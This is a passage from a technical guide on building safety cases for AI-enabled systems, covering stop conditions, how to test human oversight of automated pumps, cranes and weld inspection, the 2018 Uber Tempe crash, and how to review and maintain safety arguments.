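| Conditions for stopping | The model disconnects and warns the driver if its image freezes or the light leaves the tested range | A monitor shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands on the 737 MAX |
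| Safe state | The load hangs still, an alarm sounds below, and the driver can move it | Auto GCAS puts the F-16 into a climb and returns control to the pilot |

The team should choose the safe state with particular care because stopping isn't always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a crane load that stops above a person could still fall. The team should check that the machine can reach the safe state from every permitted action, even after the failure that made that state necessary.

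The machine may also leave the place or conditions that the team's safety argument covers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the argument into operation inside and outside the defined operating context. For operation outside it, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy to keep the risk as low as possible while outside. At the port, a sudden gust could push the wind above the limit during a lift. If the model only disconnected, the driver might still rely on it to detect people, so the crane should also warn the driver and slow the load.

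Each permission needs its own justification, as with pausing and restarting the pump. The port's argument for letting the model stop a load would not cover a later proposal to let it restart one, because the driver can take as long as needed to check that nobody is underneath.

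## Showing that the remaining human oversight will work

When a machine may act without approval, the safety case often relies on a person to catch its mistakes. If a nurse supervises pumps, for example, the safety case needs evidence that the nurse will notice a mistake and correct it before it harms a patient. A competent nurse can be present and still fail to do this, so describing the nurse's job is not enough.

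### Six conditions

Suppose the hospital's pumps use a trained model to recognise failing breathing, and a nurse at a central desk is the backup for cases the model misses. The nurse is an effective safeguard only if six conditions hold. The table gives a requirement for each, with invented figures.

| Condition | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse notices | Nurses detect at least 90% of the cases that the model misses | Replay missed cases on a simulated desk, mixed with hours of normal readings |
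| The nurse understands | Nurses distinguish failing breathing from a loose sensor in at least 95% of cases | Show them readings with known causes |
| The nurse has time | In 99% of cases, someone stops the pump within 3 minutes of the first sign | Time the whole response, including at night |
| The nurse has authority | Any nurse on duty can stop any pump without asking a doctor | Check the rules, and ask what happened to nurses who stopped a pump needlessly |
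| The nurse is not overloaded | The other figures hold with the largest permitted number of pumps | Repeat the tests at the busiest hour and at shift changes |
| The nurse stays in practice | A nurse covers the desk only after handling a simulated missed case in the past 3 months | Test nurses just before their next practice session |

By the 3/*n* rule, the nurses would have to catch about 30 missed cases in a row to show 90% detection at 95% confidence. The nurses should not know when a missed case is coming, because people watch more closely when they expect a test.

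The team also has to test the whole sequence, because each step can meet a 90% target while the sequence falls short of it. If nurses notice 95% of the missed cases, correctly interpret 95% of those, and act in time on 95% of the cases they interpret correctly, they prevent harm in only 86% of the missed cases.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why several of these conditions tend to fail together. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. She based her argument on earlier research in process plants and aircraft cockpits, not on an experiment.

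She objects to relying on an operator to watch the system because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

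Taking over is difficult because manual skills fade without use. An operator who is out of practice makes the process swing above and below the target instead of moving it smoothly to a new setting as an experienced operator would, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy control. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing, and someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this knowledge. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it.

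Even a person who pays full attention may not understand a computer's decision. If the computer makes the decision because it can consider more information more quickly than a person, the person can't check every step as it happens and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge suggests having the computer work at a speed and by a method that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. That is hard to do with a trained model, since nobody has written its method down. The hospital can still give the nurse independent information, such as the raw breathing signal or a video of the patient.

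Bainbridge's other remedies are easier to write as requirements. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, and automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The team should therefore run its test failures in a simulator.

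### Does more automation make supervisors worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that supervisors cope worse with failures as the machine takes over more of the work. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Three of them had helped test it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation.

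The meta-analysis found a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to +1) of +0.51 between the degree of automation and performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. In the six studates that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action, the correlations were +0.68 while it worked and −0.90 when it failed. This suggests that people are most vulnerable to a failure when the automation has been selecting actions for them. However, this result comes from only six studies, and most of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used students as participants.

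Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for such trade-offs among licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with several degrees of automation. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, and the study found no effect on workload or on how well they handled failures.

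In the same journal issue, Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test:

- The failure was a valve that did not close. The computerised procedure system that helped the crews kept working, so the crews never had to cope with the loss of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important, not what their current values were.
- The crews' own ratings did show a trend towards losing touch with the process.
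- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

The objection about the valve matters most for a safety case. An assistant that keeps working may well help people handle a fault elsewhere in the plant, but a supervisor of AI has to cope when the AI itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they say the question remains open there. Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted that existing experiments could predict performance in such settings. Both positions give a requirements team reason to test its own supervisors on failures of its own AI system.

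Research on drivers also gives no single figure that a team could use. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed studies of cars that keep their distance from the car ahead and of more fully automated cars. In both kinds of car, drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation than drivers in manual control, and the more automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do other tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe later findings on partial automation as mixed, both for mental workload and for glances away from the road, which increased markedly in some studies.

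### The Uber crash: a supervisor who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

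| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, with the car travelling at about 45 miles per hour |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and could no longer avoid it within its braking limits |
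| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it, and relied on the operator in that situation. But at 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop under hard braking, so nobody could have taken over in time at that point. The operator could have been an effective safeguard only by noticing the pedestrian earlier, without help from the system.

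The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also ruled out fatigue, lack of experience and poor knowledge of the system as factors. The operator therefore met several of the six conditions. She had the authority to intervene, knew how the system worked and probably had enough time, but she didn't notice the pedestrian.

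The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The crash happened after about 19 minutes of automated driving, on the operator's second loop of a set route, so limiting each watch to the half hour Bainbridge gives would not have prevented it.

Uber had also weakened the other safeguards. It had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice her distraction. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings to see how its operators behaved. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo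 systems available during automated driving.

A safety case for the test programme could have described the operator's training and duties accurately and still been wrong about the protection she provided. Recordings from normal shifts would have been better evidence. A sample showing operators looking at their phones would have been a rebutting defeater for the claim that they were watching the road.

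### The person as a protective layer

If a person checks the output of an AI function, the remaining risk depends on how many of the AI's misses the person catches:

> remaining miss rate = AI's miss rate × share of those misses that the person also misses

Suppose a model examines X-ray images of welds and misses 1 defect in 100. If a radiographer catches 90% of the missed defects, 1 in 1,000 gets through. But the defects the model misses may be faint or oddly shaped, and therefore hard for a person to see too. If the radiographer catches only half of them, 1 in 200 gets through, five times as many.

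The radiographer's average score would not show how many of the model's misses the radiographer catches. In a test with 10,000 defects, a radiographer could find 9,000 (90%) but only 50 of the 100 that the model missed. As with a guard, the team should measure the catch rate on the model's misses. At this 1% miss rate, the team would need about 3,000 representative defects to collect 30 misses, and might need a new set after retraining the model.

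The number of images the radiographer sees matters just as much. In the proposal that Britain's nuclear regulator examined, the radiographer would review only a sample of the images that the model had cleared. If the sample is one in ten and the radiographer catches half the missed defects in it, the review catches 5% of the model's misses. About 1 defect in 105 then gets through, compared with about 1 in 100 without a radiographer. Reviewing a sample can show that the model is getting worse over time, but the safety case should not count it as protection for individual welds.

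A better model can also make the radiographer less effective. Suppose a new version misses only 1 defect in 1,000. If the radiographer still caught 90% of the misses, 1 defect in 10,000 would get through. But if the radiographer starts to trust the model and catches only half, 1 in 2,000 will get through. That is only half the original combined rate of 1 in 1,000, even though the model itself misses a tenth as many defects as before.

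The supervisor also encounters misses very rarely. If 1 image in 50 shows a defect and the model misses 1 defect in 1,000, a radiographer who reviews 500 images a day will come to an image with a defect the model missed about once in 100 working days. Bainbridge thought people could not watch for events this rare. The radiographer would also get almost no feedback on whether the reviews were working.

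### Approval, veto and takeover

A person can oversee a machine by approving each action, by vetoing an announced action, or by monitoring the machine and taking over when necessary. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but leaves the choice between these forms largely to the provider. An important practical difference is that if the person doesn't respond, the machine doesn't act under the first form but goes ahead under the other two.

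| Form of oversight | If the person does not respond | When it is credible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine does not act | Waiting is safe, and the person has independent information and time to use it | A nurse examines the patient before the pump restarts the drug |
| Veto | The machine acts | Acting is the safer default, and the veto period covers slow responses | The pump lowers its maximum dose after ten minutes unless a nurse objects |
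| Monitoring with takeover | The machine carries on, perhaps wrongly | The danger develops slowly, or the machine can reach a safe state by itself | An operator takes over a chemical tank that warms over several minutes |

Approval has the advantage of keeping the person involved in each decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation in a simulated combat task. At the partial level, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task at this level than under full automation. This result supports leaving the final decision to the pilot, but it does not show that pilots would reject a target the computer had misidentified.

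If a nurse approves 200 proposed restarts in a row and all of them are correct, approval may become a habit. A team can test whether the oversight works by including wrong proposals in a simulation and counting how many the nurse rejects.

With a veto, the machine acts unless someone stops it, so it will also act if the alert goes to the wrong desk, the link fails or the nurse is busy with another patient. The requirements should state what the machine does when it can't confirm that the alert reached someone. They should also limit the harm a wrong action can do, because some vetoes will come too late.

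Monitoring with takeover demands the most of the person, who may have to notice the problem, work out what is happening and act within a single time budget. Bainbridge considers it usable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, and she opposes building the process if that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable. Between these extremes, operators can gain some time with actions they practise often on a realistic simulator.

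A machine can make a takeover easier by detecting when it is nearing its limits and alerting the person early, but the team then has to test the alert as part of the safeguard. The Uber system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for an alarm to help. If the machine can reach a safe state by itself, the person has time to take over afterwards, and the safety case depends much less on a quick reaction.

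### Responsibility and blame

A person who catches few errors may still have an important role. Many people think a human being must answer for the consequences of some decisions, such as whether to use a weapon or withdraw treatment. Bainbridge also expected the public to reject high-risk systems without a human component. On this view, a machine's better test score isn't enough to justify taking control away from a person.

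In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) use "responsibility gap" to mean that no person can appropriately answer for what an AI system does. To avoid such a gap, they argue, at least one person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Their argument supports human control only where the person can understand the output and change the result.

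Nominal oversight, where a person is formally in charge but can't realistically intervene, can also make a system more dangerous, because the designers may remove another safeguard when they are counting on the person. Suppose an ultrasonic test catches 80% of the weld defects that the model misses, so that 1 defect in 500 gets through. If the company replaces the test with a radiographer who catches half of the defects the model misses, 1 in 200 gets through. Uber made a similar exchange when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on its operator.

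Nominal oversight can also shift blame. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that organisations sometimes transfer liability for AI errors to designated reviewers, even when the documentation is transparent. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and the operator had a duty to watch. But the managers who removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings had more control over whether the safeguard worked.

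These arguments are compatible if the team separates responsibility for a decision from protection against an error. A doctor can be responsible for the limits within which the pump acts, because the doctor has time to understand and change them. The nurse at the desk can be responsible for responding to alarms, but not for catching every silent failure among 40 pumps. A reviewer can ask whether the named person could realistically have prevented the harm by doing everything the job required. If not, responsibility belongs with someone who could have changed the design, the staffing or the limits.

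### Deriving oversight requirements for generative AI

Mao and colleagues also propose a method for finding such mismatches while a team writes requirements. They designed it for software that uses generative AI. Their example is an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm, where a paralegal checks each suggested change and a senior lawyer oversees the process.

The method has four steps:

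1. **Describe the system.** The analyst notes how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see. The contract assistant scores low on both, and the contracts are highly sensitive.
2. **Describe the human roles.** The analyst records each person's authority and how they interact with the system. The paralegal validates individual changes, while the senior lawyer monitors the process.
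3. **Compare the two.** The paralegal has to approve changes without being able to trace the reasons for them, which Mao and colleagues call an accountability gap. The senior lawyer has an ownership gap, because several people share responsibility and nobody clearly holds it.
4. **Derive requirements.** The analyst turns each gap into goals, looks for obstacles, and writes requirements for the software and the people. For example, the assistant must show its sources and a confidence indicator, the paralegal must verify the evidence, and the senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

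A reference table lists a likely gap for each of 20 combinations of system and role. It could help a team that would otherwise write only "a human reviews the output".

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant wrote requirements for two hospital systems, using an ordinary goal-based method for one system and that method plus the new analysis for the other. Two experts then rated the results on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them.

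| Quality of the requirements | Ordinary method | With the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceable links between gaps and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceable reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new analysis took only about a minute and a half longer on average. It made the requirements more consistent and easier to trace, but hardly more complete. Completeness may matter most for safety, because a missing requirement can leave a hazard without a safeguard.

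The participants liked the method more than the expert ratings would suggest, giving it 4.33 out of 5 for being more effective overall. But the questionnaire asked whether they agreed that the new method was better, which may have encouraged them to agree. In the procedure Mao and colleagues describe, participants also used the ordinary method first, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

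Mao and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were students or early in their careers and that nobody has yet tried the method in an industrial project. They also reduce control and transparency to "high" or "low", and do not examine how an organisation's incentives affect oversight. The study assessed written requirements, so it can't show whether the people who follow them would catch more errors.

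The contract example illustrates why this matters. The requirement that the paralegal verify the evidence for each change assigns a duty, but it doesn't state how many changes the paralegal has to check in an hour or how many bad ones may get through. A testable version, with invented figures, could read:

> While reviewing no more than 30 suggested changes per hour, paralegals shall reject at least 90% of the unsupported changes that the firm inserts among genuine ones as a test.

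If the paralegals fail this test, the firm can give them more time, improve the evidence they see, or stop relying on their review as a safeguard.

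## Writing the argument and testing it in review

If the team hands over the need, the comparison, the task allocation and the oversight tests as separate reports, a reviewer can't easily see whether they support the decision. The team can instead arrange them under four top claims:

1. The need is real.
2. AI is justified against the alternatives.
3. The degree of autonomy is justified for each task.
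4. The remaining human oversight is effective.

The table shows these claims for the hospital's painkiller pump, which uses a trained model to recognise failing breathing and automatically pauses the drug. Each claim's owner answers the reviewer's questions about it and keeps it up to date.

| Claim | Sub-claims | Evidence | Assumptions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The need is real | Patients come to harm between nurses' visits; the target for detection follows from that harm | Incident records for two years; a doctor's reasons for the target | Staff report most incidents | Ward manager |
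| AI is justified against the alternatives | A conventional alarm misses the target; the model meets it and prevents more harm than it causes | Tests of both on the same patients; a hazard analysis | Future patients resemble those in the tests | Lead engineer |
| The degree of autonomy is justified for each task | Waiting for approval of a pause would harm patients; a wrong pause does little harm; a restart can wait for a nurse | Response times at night; a study of wrong pauses | The ward keeps its layout and staffing | Doctor who approves the pause rule |
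| The remaining oversight is effective | Nurses notice the cases that the model misses, understand them and act in time | Simulated missed cases at the busiest hour | Nurses attend their practice sessions | Head of nursing |

A claim that the team states without support is an assumption, so a reviewer should read the fourth column especially carefully. For example, if staff report only half of the incidents, the need is greater than the records show, and the baseline for the comparison is wrong.

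As with the robot arm, the claims about AI and autonomy can fail separately. If the nurses fail their tests, the hospital can improve the oversight or limit the pump so that less depends on them, but the whole justification fails if the need isn't real.

The team also has to explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues call this explanation a side claim, which they often leave out of an outline but expect in a real safety case. For the choice of AI, the side claim might be that the hospital could not have bought or built a better conventional alarm. Without this side claim, both sub-claims could be true even if a better alarm would make the model unnecessary.

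### Where the claims fit in published methods

Teams often build safety cases from published templates. The best-known templates for autonomous systems and AI come from Adelard and the University of York. None of the templates described here requires a team to show that conventional logic would be inadequate, so the team has to add that claim itself.

Adelard's requirements template, by Bloomfield and colleagues, has the top claim that a system which meets its requirements will be acceptably safe. The team supports it by showing that the requirements have three properties:

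- **Well-defined:** each requirement is clear, testable and feasible.
- **Complete:** together they cover every applicable safety issue.
- **Valid:** meeting them makes the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

Requirements can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the pump must stop the drug within 2 seconds when breathing fails. That rule is well-defined, but the requirements are incomplete if none of them covers a sensor that falls off.

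The claim about need fits under "well-defined", because Bloomfield and colleagues want each requirement to be necessary and traceable to a need that stakeholders have stated. The comparison with conventional options fits under "valid", where the team lists possible ways to control the risk and decides which are practicable.

The template by Bloomfield and colleagues is for a system that already includes machine learning. They mention three intended uses: speeding up a task with formally defined inputs, handling inputs such as live video that nobody can specify in detail, and adapting to changing conditions. A team using the template doesn't have to show that its system fits any of these. Bloomfield and colleagues also left the analysis of human tasks to future work, so the template gives less help with autonomy and oversight.

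SACE, York's method for autonomous systems, starts once someone has settled the system concept. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to define what the system will do autonomously and how it shares responsibility with people, but they do not ask it to justify this division. They acknowledge that someone must weigh the new risks of autonomy against its benefits, but leave that judgement outside the method. The team can add its reasons for autonomy to the concept document, which stakeholders must agree on before the rest of the work begins.

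SACE is more useful for limiting autonomy. In one of its examples, an insulin pump that loses its link to the patient's records may be unable to change the dose until the link returns or a healthcare professional acts. Another requirement, that the pump's alarms must not needlessly distract intensive care nurses, would support the claim about oversight.

The choice of AI could go into the later stage of SACE where designers justify their key decisions and an independent person reviews them. But the designers only have to show that a decision helps the system meet its safety requirements. A trained model could pass this test even if a simple alarm would do the same job.

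AMLAS, York's method for learned components, starts after a team has chosen to use AI. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team takes the safety requirements for a component and builds an argument about its data, training, testing and use. In the first stage, the team still states the requirements without reference to any technology. In the paper's example, a car must detect stop signs on its path, in the correct location, in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

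They set a target for a trained model only in the next stage, where they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed, false and misplaced detections. For the claim about AI, the team can check whether a conventional option, such as a map of known stop signs, would also meet the earlier requirement, which doesn't specify a technology.

York's Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument combines SACE and AMLAS with an ethical argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes one part on the benefits of using the AI system and another on whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed, so that, for example, no group bears the risks without receiving any benefit. These parts come closest to addressing why a project uses AI.

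Even so, a conventional device, such as the fence at the port, might bring the same benefit. One example in Habli and colleagues does include a baseline. A neural network that detects wildfires from a satellite must raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month. This requirement limits the harm from choosing AI, but it doesn't show whether a conventional program on the same satellite could do as well.

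### Reviewing the argument with defeaters

A reviewer tests the argument by looking for defeaters. Adelard collected many of its examples of defeaters at workshops with outside experts, who are less likely to share the team's assumptions. The table gives ten defeaters that a reviewer might raise about the pump.

| Reason for doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| **Weak baseline:** the team compared the model only with hourly visits by a nurse | Results for the best conventional alarm on the same patients |
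| **Need written around the product:** the detection target matches the supplier's brochure | A doctor's reasons for the target, dated before the supplier's first visit |
| **Unequal effort:** engineers spent six months on the model and a day on the alarm | Records of the work on each, and a new test after a specialist has improved the alarm |
| **Test data unlike the operating context:** the model's test patients were awake, but most patients on the ward are asleep at night | Results for sleeping patients, reported separately |
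| **Benefit counted twice:** the hospital credits the same prevented injuries to the pump and to an extra night nurse | Estimates for each measure alone and for both together |
| **Shared failure:** a loose sensor misleads both the model and the guard | Tests of the guard in cases where the model fails |
| **Approval dismissed too easily:** the team timed nurses with a confusing alert | New response times with a clear alert and enough staff |
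| **Supervisor named without a workload analysis:** one nurse watches 40 pumps and has other duties | A timed trial with 40 pumps at the busiest hour |
| **Influence of the machine:** nurses see the model's verdict before they examine the patient | A trial in which some of the verdicts are wrong |
| **Official procedure only:** the team studied the ward's rules but not its actual work | Observation of several shifts, including nights |

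Double-counted benefits are easy to miss when different people write the estimates. Suppose 10 patients a year are harmed because their breathing slows. The pump alone would prevent 6 of these injuries, and an extra night nurse alone would prevent 5. Adding the two estimates gives 11 prevented injuries, more than the 10 that occur. If the hospital hires the nurse first, 5 injuries remain, so the pump can prevent at most 5 more, and perhaps only 3.

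A weak baseline can also be hard to spot if it is the system already in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI with people or machines whose safety nobody formally certified. Evidence that the AI is "no worse" then shows little about whether it is safe. For the pump, the team would also have to show that the current number of injuries is tolerable, or set a stricter target.

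A need can be written around a technology even when the selection looks systematic. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, used a scoring table to choose one of four aviation functions for a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They gave weights of 9 each to having an existing AI implementation, the complexity of the AI and how publishable the work would be, but only 1 to safety criticality. They chose a function that aligns an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. These criteria suit research into AI assurance, but if a manufacturer used them to choose a product, a reviewer should doubt that the aircraft needed it.

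Differences between the rules and actual work can affect both the need for an AI function and the allocation of tasks. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to go ahead and write the prescription later. A system that requires an electronic prescription first would follow the official procedure but could delay the drug.

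The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. If the model's tests included no patients receiving extra oxygen, the team can test the model on such patients or exclude them from using the pump. Excluding them reduces the pump's benefit, so the team has to check whether the pump still meets the need. The ward staff also have to know about the limit.

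Reviewers could raise doubts indefinitely, because they can also doubt the answers and each other's competence. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against adding disproportionate complexity to a safety case in this way. A practical rule is to stop pursuing a doubt when no plausible answer to it would change the decision, and to record why.

### Recording each defeater

If the team records only its final answer, a later reviewer may not know who raised the doubt, which version of the model it concerned or why the team dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record to prevent this. They drew on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria, which they grouped under six questions. A shortened card for the pump might look like this:

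| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt, and how did it arise? | The tests included no patients on extra oxygen. A reviewer noticed this when comparing the test records with ward admissions. |
| Who raised it? | An anaesthetist from another hospital |
| When? | At the requirements review, for version 2 of the model |
| Where does it apply? | To the breathing model, for about one patient in five |
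| Why does it matter? | Extra oxygen can keep blood oxygen normal while breathing slows, so the model may react too late to prevent a death. |
| How will the team deal with it? | Exclude these patients until the model passes a test on 300 of them. Staff might still connect one by mistake. Check again after every update. |

The last entry includes the remaining risk and the event that would make the team revisit the doubt. Gohar and colleagues also want the card to keep the discussion, including rejected arguments, because these can be as informative as accepted ones.

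They tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet run user studies or tested them more widely, so it is unclear whether reviewers who use cards find more problems or resolve them better. Completing a full card for every small doubt could also take a lot of time, so a team could reserve full cards for defeaters that might change the decision and write a line or two about the rest.

### Leveson's objection

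Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret what they find as supporting that conclusion. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

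Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. An official review criticised this after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Many people involved in the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

The objection applies especially to justifying AI, because somebody often wants the product before anyone has written down the need. The team may then treat the comparison with conventional logic as a formality.

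Supporters of safety cases can reply that independent reviewers should look for evidence against the claims. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of high-risk systems may have to come from a different organisation. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim under review. The hospital could ask an engineer to argue that the ward doesn't need AI, and provide the time and money to build a better conventional alarm.

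Review is a good answer to the criticism that nobody looks for contrary evidence, but only if the reviewers have enough freedom. If they see only the team's documents, they can question the tests described there but may never learn of an incident the team left out. They should therefore have access to the original records and list the hazards themselves before reading the team's list. They should also start early, while the hospital can still reject AI without losing much money.

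Defeaters can create false confidence if the team chooses easy ones and answers them all. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation makes such gaming easier. The hospital can test its review by adding five known flaws to a draft. If the reviewers find only two, their approval of the final version is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Leveson's objection therefore remains partly unanswered. Bloomfield and colleagues don't cover methods for reducing bias, and Gohar and colleagues haven't measured whether their cards reduce it. Habli and colleagues also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating safety, and they think industries adopt them mainly because the approach seems sensible. A hospital that uses a safety case should still carry out a separate hazard analysis, and the team that wants the pump should not be able to remove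 findings from that analysis.

### Turning the argument into requirements

If the argument stays in a separate document, designers may change something it depends on without noticing. The team can prevent this by linking each claim to requirements and each requirement to a test. For the pump, one chain might be:

- **Claim:** patients would come to harm if the pump waited for a nurse's approval.
- **System requirement:** the pump shall stop the drug within 2 seconds after 30 seconds of failing breathing.
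- **Component requirements:** the model shall send a stop signal within 1 second, and the motor shall stop within 0.5 seconds of receiving it.
- **Test:** engineers time the whole sequence with recorded breathing signals.

Hawkins and colleagues insist that a link must come with an explanation of why meeting the lower requirements would satisfy the higher one. For the pump, the model and the motor use 1.5 of the 2 seconds, leaving half a second for the signal to travel between them. If a designer later adds a slower connection, the link shows that the change affects the reason for letting the pump act alone.

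Some requirements apply to other parts of the system. In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues require the chance of a false detection to stay below 1% in each frame. At 30 frames per second, a detector just within this limit could report a sign that isn't there about every three seconds. The component that decides when to brake therefore needs its own requirement, such as waiting until the detector has reported the sign in several frames.

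Paul and colleagues do something similar for runway alignment. The neural network may be unable to detect its own errors, so they use three perception units and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. As with a guard, the argument also needs evidence that the units don't fail together.

An assumption the team can't test yet becomes a condition on a later stage. For example, the hospital must not connect the pump to a patient until the final model passes a test on recordings its developers have never seen. As with the port's crane, each condition needs an owner, a threshold and a consequence for missing it.

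### Reopening the argument

The team should extend its list of events that reopen the comparison to cover all four claims.

| Event | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | AI and oversight, because the new version may miss different cases |
| Another ward wants the pumps | All four |
| A new conventional alarm meets the target | AI |
| The ward has fewer nurses at night | Autonomy and oversight |
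| Nurses fail a test with missed cases | Oversight, and autonomy if the pump's limits depend on it |

Updates need extra care if an outside supplier maintains the model. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may change a model without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one the team tested. The hospital could require the supplier to announce every update and keep the old version available until the new one has passed its tests.

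Automatic monitoring can detect only events specified beforehand. It might record a new software version but miss a gradual change in the kind of patients on the ward. The hospital should therefore also schedule regular reviews.

Lee and colleagues propose that developers build the safety case, an outside body checks it and a registry keeps the approved versions. Even a small hospital can divide the work this way by asking someone outside the project to keep the records. After an accident, investigators can then see what the hospital accepted and on what evidence.

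### Accepting, returning or rejecting the argument

A reviewer should return an argument if it lacks evidence that the team could reasonably obtain, and reject an argument if the evidence contradicts a claim and no practicable change would fix the problem. If the claim about AI fails, the team can still propose the same function with conventional logic. The reviewer can accept the argument if nothing in the table applies.

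| Check | Return it if | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The target has no source, or the requirement names a technology without a reason | The present system already meets the need |
| AI | The comparison leaves out a plausible conventional option | A conventional option meets the requirements with no more risk |
| Autonomy | A task has no reason or limits of its own | A wrong action could cause serious harm that no practicable limit would prevent |
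| Oversight | Nobody has tested the supervisors under a realistic workload | Safety depends on people who cannot act in time |
| Defeaters | A doubt that could change the decision has no answer | A defeater shows that a necessary claim is false |
| Later stages | A condition has no owner, threshold or consequence | Safety depends on a condition that nobody can meet |

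## A worked example: a driverless vehicle in a shared yard

A logistics company wants ten driverless vehicles to carry pallets between a warehouse and its loading docks. Lorry drivers and dock staff cross the same yard on foot, so fencing off the vehicles' routes would stop the work. The company and its numbers are illustrative, but the scanner data and the legal rules are real.

Each vehicle travels at 10 km/h (2.78 metres per second), takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A conventional laser scanner on the front covers the 4 metres ahead. The vehicle stops whenever something enters that area, and a supervisor in a control room then restarts it.

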